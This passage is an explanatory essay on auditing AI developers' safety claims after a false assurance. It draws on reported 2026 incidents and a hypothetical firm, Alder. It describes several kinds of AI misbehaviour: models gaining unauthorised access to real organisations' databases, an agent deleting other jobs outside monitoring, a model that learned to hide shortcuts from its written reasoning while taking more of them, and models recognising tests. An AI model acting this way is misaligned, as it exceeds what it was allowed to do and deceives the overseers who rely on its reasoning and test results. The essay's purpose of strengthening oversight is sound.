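They also have to check that they are searching all the relevant records. Anthropic's first search in July covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious one, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, an outside firm that supplied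 the tests. PG&E and its earthquake consultant had also failed to control what passed between them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the July search missed a set of transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

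Finding all four incidents is some evidence that the search worked. If it could detect only half of such incidents, it would have found all four one time in 16. But Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search, so they were not a fair test of whether it could find unfamiliar ones. An outside reviewer could plant disguised examples that the designers had never seen and count how many the search found. The reviewer could also read a few hundred transcripts picked at random from the roughly 472 million that the software did not flag.

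On 2 September, Casar asked Anthropic whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, the company disclosed the fourth, the January incident. Its July statement had given the number of incidents it had identified and promised to update the account, so the statement was not proven false. But an authority that had accepted that number as final would have missed the fourth incident.

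### Training errors that weaken the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or deception. Reading it is less useful if training has taught a model to leave those signs out.

Google disclosed in October 2026 that, during one training run, it had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts. The model then discussed shortcuts less often but took more of them without mentioning them. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated how much its behaviour had improved. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

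Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations caused some runs to accidentally train models on their written reasoning. In April the company froze changes to its training environments, the tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or ways to win by cheating. Staff had to fix and recertify those environments before using them again.

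This resembled a small design verification programme, except that the company ran it alone. Its reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer. An outside reviewer should therefore examine a sample of the dismissed warnings too.

Both companies disclosed these mistakes themselves, and the disclosures do not prove that either had given a false safety assurance. To find out, reviewers would have to establish which models came from the affected runs and whether the company had cited those models' written reasoning as evidence of safety. At Alder, reviewers should read the code that calculated rewards in every run that contributed to the model and check whether it used the written reasoning.

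### Inspecting weights, logs, machines and people

The test results are only as reliable as the underlying files, so inspectors should copy and hash the logs before anyone at Alder prepares an explanation. But anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model, so it is safer for inspectors to test the weights on Alder's own machines and check the hashes themselves.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked under similar conditions when they examined OpenAI's monitoring of its agents in July and August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the premises. They found vulnerabilities, and OpenAI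 said it had patched those that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. A recheck should include a return visit to test the repairs.

Logs cannot help if nobody recorded the activity. One incident in Anthropic's August report began when an employee working outside the logging and monitoring systems gave an agent a loosely defined task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted many other jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found out only because of the deletions. It believed that the agent had meant to delete only its own jobs, but had no monitoring record to confirm this.

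The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that about 50,000 people working through outside vendors used Claude without its biological weapons filters between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had. Excluding deliberate safety tests, it examined 62 transcripts that the search flagged and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Anthropic could do this check because it had kept transcripts, but the check could not cover any it had deleted.

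For Alder's ten unmonitored weeks, the inspectors may have to rely on network traffic, changes to files, and the schedule showing which jobs ran on which machines. At Alder's computing sites, they can compare the schedule with the machines installed there. They should also add up the hours the chips spent working. If the declared training, tests and services account for only 9.4 million of 10 million chip-hours, the other 600,000 might have gone to failed jobs or to a model that Alder never mentioned.

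Inspectors should interview the engineers who created the exemptions, the people who dismissed alerts and the contractors who built the tests. They should ask what staff saw, as well as whether they knew of any violations, because staff may notice a problem without escalating its significance. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged that this happened when an internal team noticed its models' unauthorised communication in late May. The resident engineer at North Anna made a similar mistake.

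People who write safety documents may know which sentences caused arguments. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned and publicly criticised the industry's carelessness. An inspector could ask him whether he had doubted any particular claim in those reports, though his public criticism did not identify a false one.

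### The records Alder must have kept

Most of these checks are impossible unless Alder kept the right files before anyone suspected a problem.

| Record | What reviewers can check with it |
|---|---|
| Weights of every version tested, released or used internally, with dated hashes | Whether Alder tested the model it released |
| The software, instructions and filters used with each version | Whether a rerun reproduces the original conditions |
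| Training code, data lists, reward calculations and regular checkpoints | What Alder trained the model to do, and whether an error affected other models |
| Every test attempt, including failed and abandoned ones | Whether Alder reported only favourable results |
| Server, network and job records | Whether the model ran outside the monitoring system |
| Monitoring settings, alerts and reasons for dismissing them | What the monitor checked and how staff responded |
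| Drafts, objections and minutes of release decisions | Which evidence the decision relied on, and who doubted it |
| Unredacted safety reports and the reasons for each redaction | Whether the public version left out something important |

Storing the weights is cheap. A model with 2 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes, which would cost about $100 a month to store at $25 per terabyte. Checkpoints from which engineers can restart training are several times larger, and the logs may be larger still. The logs can contain customers' private conversations, so the law should limit how long they are kept and who may read them.

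To verify a training record, a reviewer can pick two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them with the recorded data and settings, and compare the result with the later checkpoint. Repeating 1% of the steps takes about 1% of the original computation. The weights may not match exactly because of small differences between machines, so the reviewer needs to agree in advance on how large a difference is acceptable. Training is harder to repeat when the model uses live websites or other software that changes.

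Alder should send the authority the hashes during training. If it produces the records only after an accusation, the reviewer cannot easily tell whether someone invented them later. The inspectors also need to count the chip-hours, because even a perfect record of one run does not reveal another run that Alder left off the list.

### Auditing earlier system cards and risk reports

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Suppose Alder has published four system cards and two risk reports over the past 18 months. The auditors list every factual claim in these documents and first check those that relied on the incomplete monitoring or on tests of an earlier version. They then check a random sample of the rest, because those claims may be wrong for other reasons.

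The missing filters at Anthropic are a good example of why auditors should recheck earlier claims. Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off for the vendors' traffic. According to ai.rud.is, the company had not noticed the gap at the time and later raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An auditor would compare the exact wording of each earlier document with what the filters covered. Anthropic might have been right to say that it used filters on its public service, but it would have been wrong to say that it used them on all traffic.

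A report's facts can be correct without justifying its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk from AI automating research was low, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR expected the company to revise the public version. An auditor should record this as a gap in the argument, separately from any false statements.

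### What METR saw in October and November

METR's two reviews of the August Risk Report relied on very different levels of access. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They had only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but made no redactions, and they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's publication review.

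Jurkovic and colleagues thought it most likely that Anthropic had correctly rated the risk as low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They had no logs or models to test, so they could judge the argument but not independently verify the facts behind it.

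METR had much more information for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to a German version in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They received data on training and computing power, test results for internal models, and the company's forecasts, and had access to interviews. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

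In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research by then.

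This doesn't prove that Anthropic made a false statement. Its August figure compared research with and without AI, while METR's compared progress in two periods. METR also worked until late October, and its estimate had a wide range. To prove a falsehood, an investigator would need to know what Anthropic's staff had measured by August and what they had left out. Determining that was not part of METR's task, which was to estimate the acceleration.

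### Proposals for outside audits

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each as a whole company instead of one model at a time. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR recommended that the industry adopt periodic assessments of this kind.

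METR acknowledged the pilot's weaknesses. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Companies could also redact that information, and METR disclosed redactions only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary audits after a company has made a false statement, because the company then has more to hide.

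METR's *Updates* also list a July 2026 proposal on how independent researchers could investigate an AI agent that seriously violates people's intentions. It covers the questions they should answer, the access they might need and how they should share the findings. The proposal suits Alder's case better than a periodic assessment because it starts from an incident. But AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times. Company devices and a one-year ban on working for competitors would reduce this risk. The company should not be able to use that risk as a reason to choose which logs the inspectors see.

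Another proposal, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, would have developers give their private tests to outside organisations to run. The questions would stay secret, but others could see the results. Until such organisations exist, developers would agree on common methods and publish joint results for current and retired models. The proposal cites Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Outside testing would make it harder for Alder to choose a favourable version or discard bad results, but it would not help check claims about internal monitoring.

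A government body can also run the tests itself. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute held the records and published its findings in early August, before Anthropic had reviewed them. An authority that runs its own tests does not have to ask the developer for the records. But these tests caused the harm, so the authority would have to secure its test systems at least as well as it expects developers to secure theirs.

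### How far the comparison with reactors holds

Alder may have replaced the model by the time the recheck begins. The retired version is still worth rechecking because developers use their experience with old models to argue that new ones are safe, and that argument is weaker if the older evidence was wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the models it covers.

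An archived model is also easier to retest than an old reactor, because its weights do not corrode and reviewers can make exact copies. Reviewers can reproduce a closed test exactly, but they may only be able to approximate how an agent behaved on the internet last year, because the websites and services it used are harder to restore than the model.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that could recognise an emissions test. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so there may be no obvious code to find, and repeating a test on archived weights could reproduce a misleading result. METR (2026) was concerned that test recognition weakened the evidence in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

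The reviewers can compare the test results with Alder's logs of ordinary work, when the model had less reason to suspect a test. They can also restart the model from the same point in a task many times, changing one detail each time. Anthropic said it was doing experiments like this on its own incidents. An archived model does not remember earlier attempts, so it cannot adapt as the reviewers learn more. These methods are better for studying a model's behaviour than for measuring dangerous abilities that it rarely uses in ordinary work. For those abilities, the authority should require a wider margin between the test result and the limit.

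Companies have good reasons to redact some evidence, since details of a safeguard can help people defeat it. But redactions can leave the public unable to judge a reviewer's conclusions. METR admitted that its November assessment had this problem, because Anthropic had removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Casar made a similar objection to Anthropic's assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the July incidents. He wrote that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs.

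The authority and its reviewers should see everything, even if the public cannot. Anthropic (2025) showed METR the redacted passages of its report on sabotage risk and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) confirms that METR received both the redacted and unredacted versions. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. In a compulsory recheck, the authority should decide which redactions to allow. The reviewers should publish how much they examined and how far each conclusion depends on secret evidence.

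Reviewers at Diablo Canyon could compare each pipe with stress limits that the industry had already accepted. AI developers mostly set their own limits and can revise them. Anthropic's August report, for instance, includes updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An authority can still hold Alder to the limits it had published when its officer swore the statement. It can also check whether Alder monitored all internal use, which doesn't require deciding how much risk is acceptable. But a recheck cannot show that a model is safe enough if the model passed every test and the tests were poor. Regulators would need to agree on criteria for judging that, and those criteria do not yet exist.

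Diablo Canyon's recheck took nearly three years, while AI developers can replace a model within weeks or months. METR published its October review about three months after the date the Risk Report covered, and by then it had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A three-year recheck of Alder would come too late to help decide whether to keep the original model on sale.

Many of the checks can go much faster than they did at a reactor. Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to search. Computers can compare hashes and repeat thousands of test attempts without waiting for physical repairs. Interviews and disputed judgements take longer, and METR spent 11 weeks on research acceleration alone. The authority should therefore start with facts that affect several models, such as whether Alder has a complete list of internal uses. Until Alder has corrected the monitoring,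 it should not be able to rely on the same assurance for its next model. To release that model sooner, Alder could supply new evidence that does not depend on the disputed records, and the reviewers could check that first.
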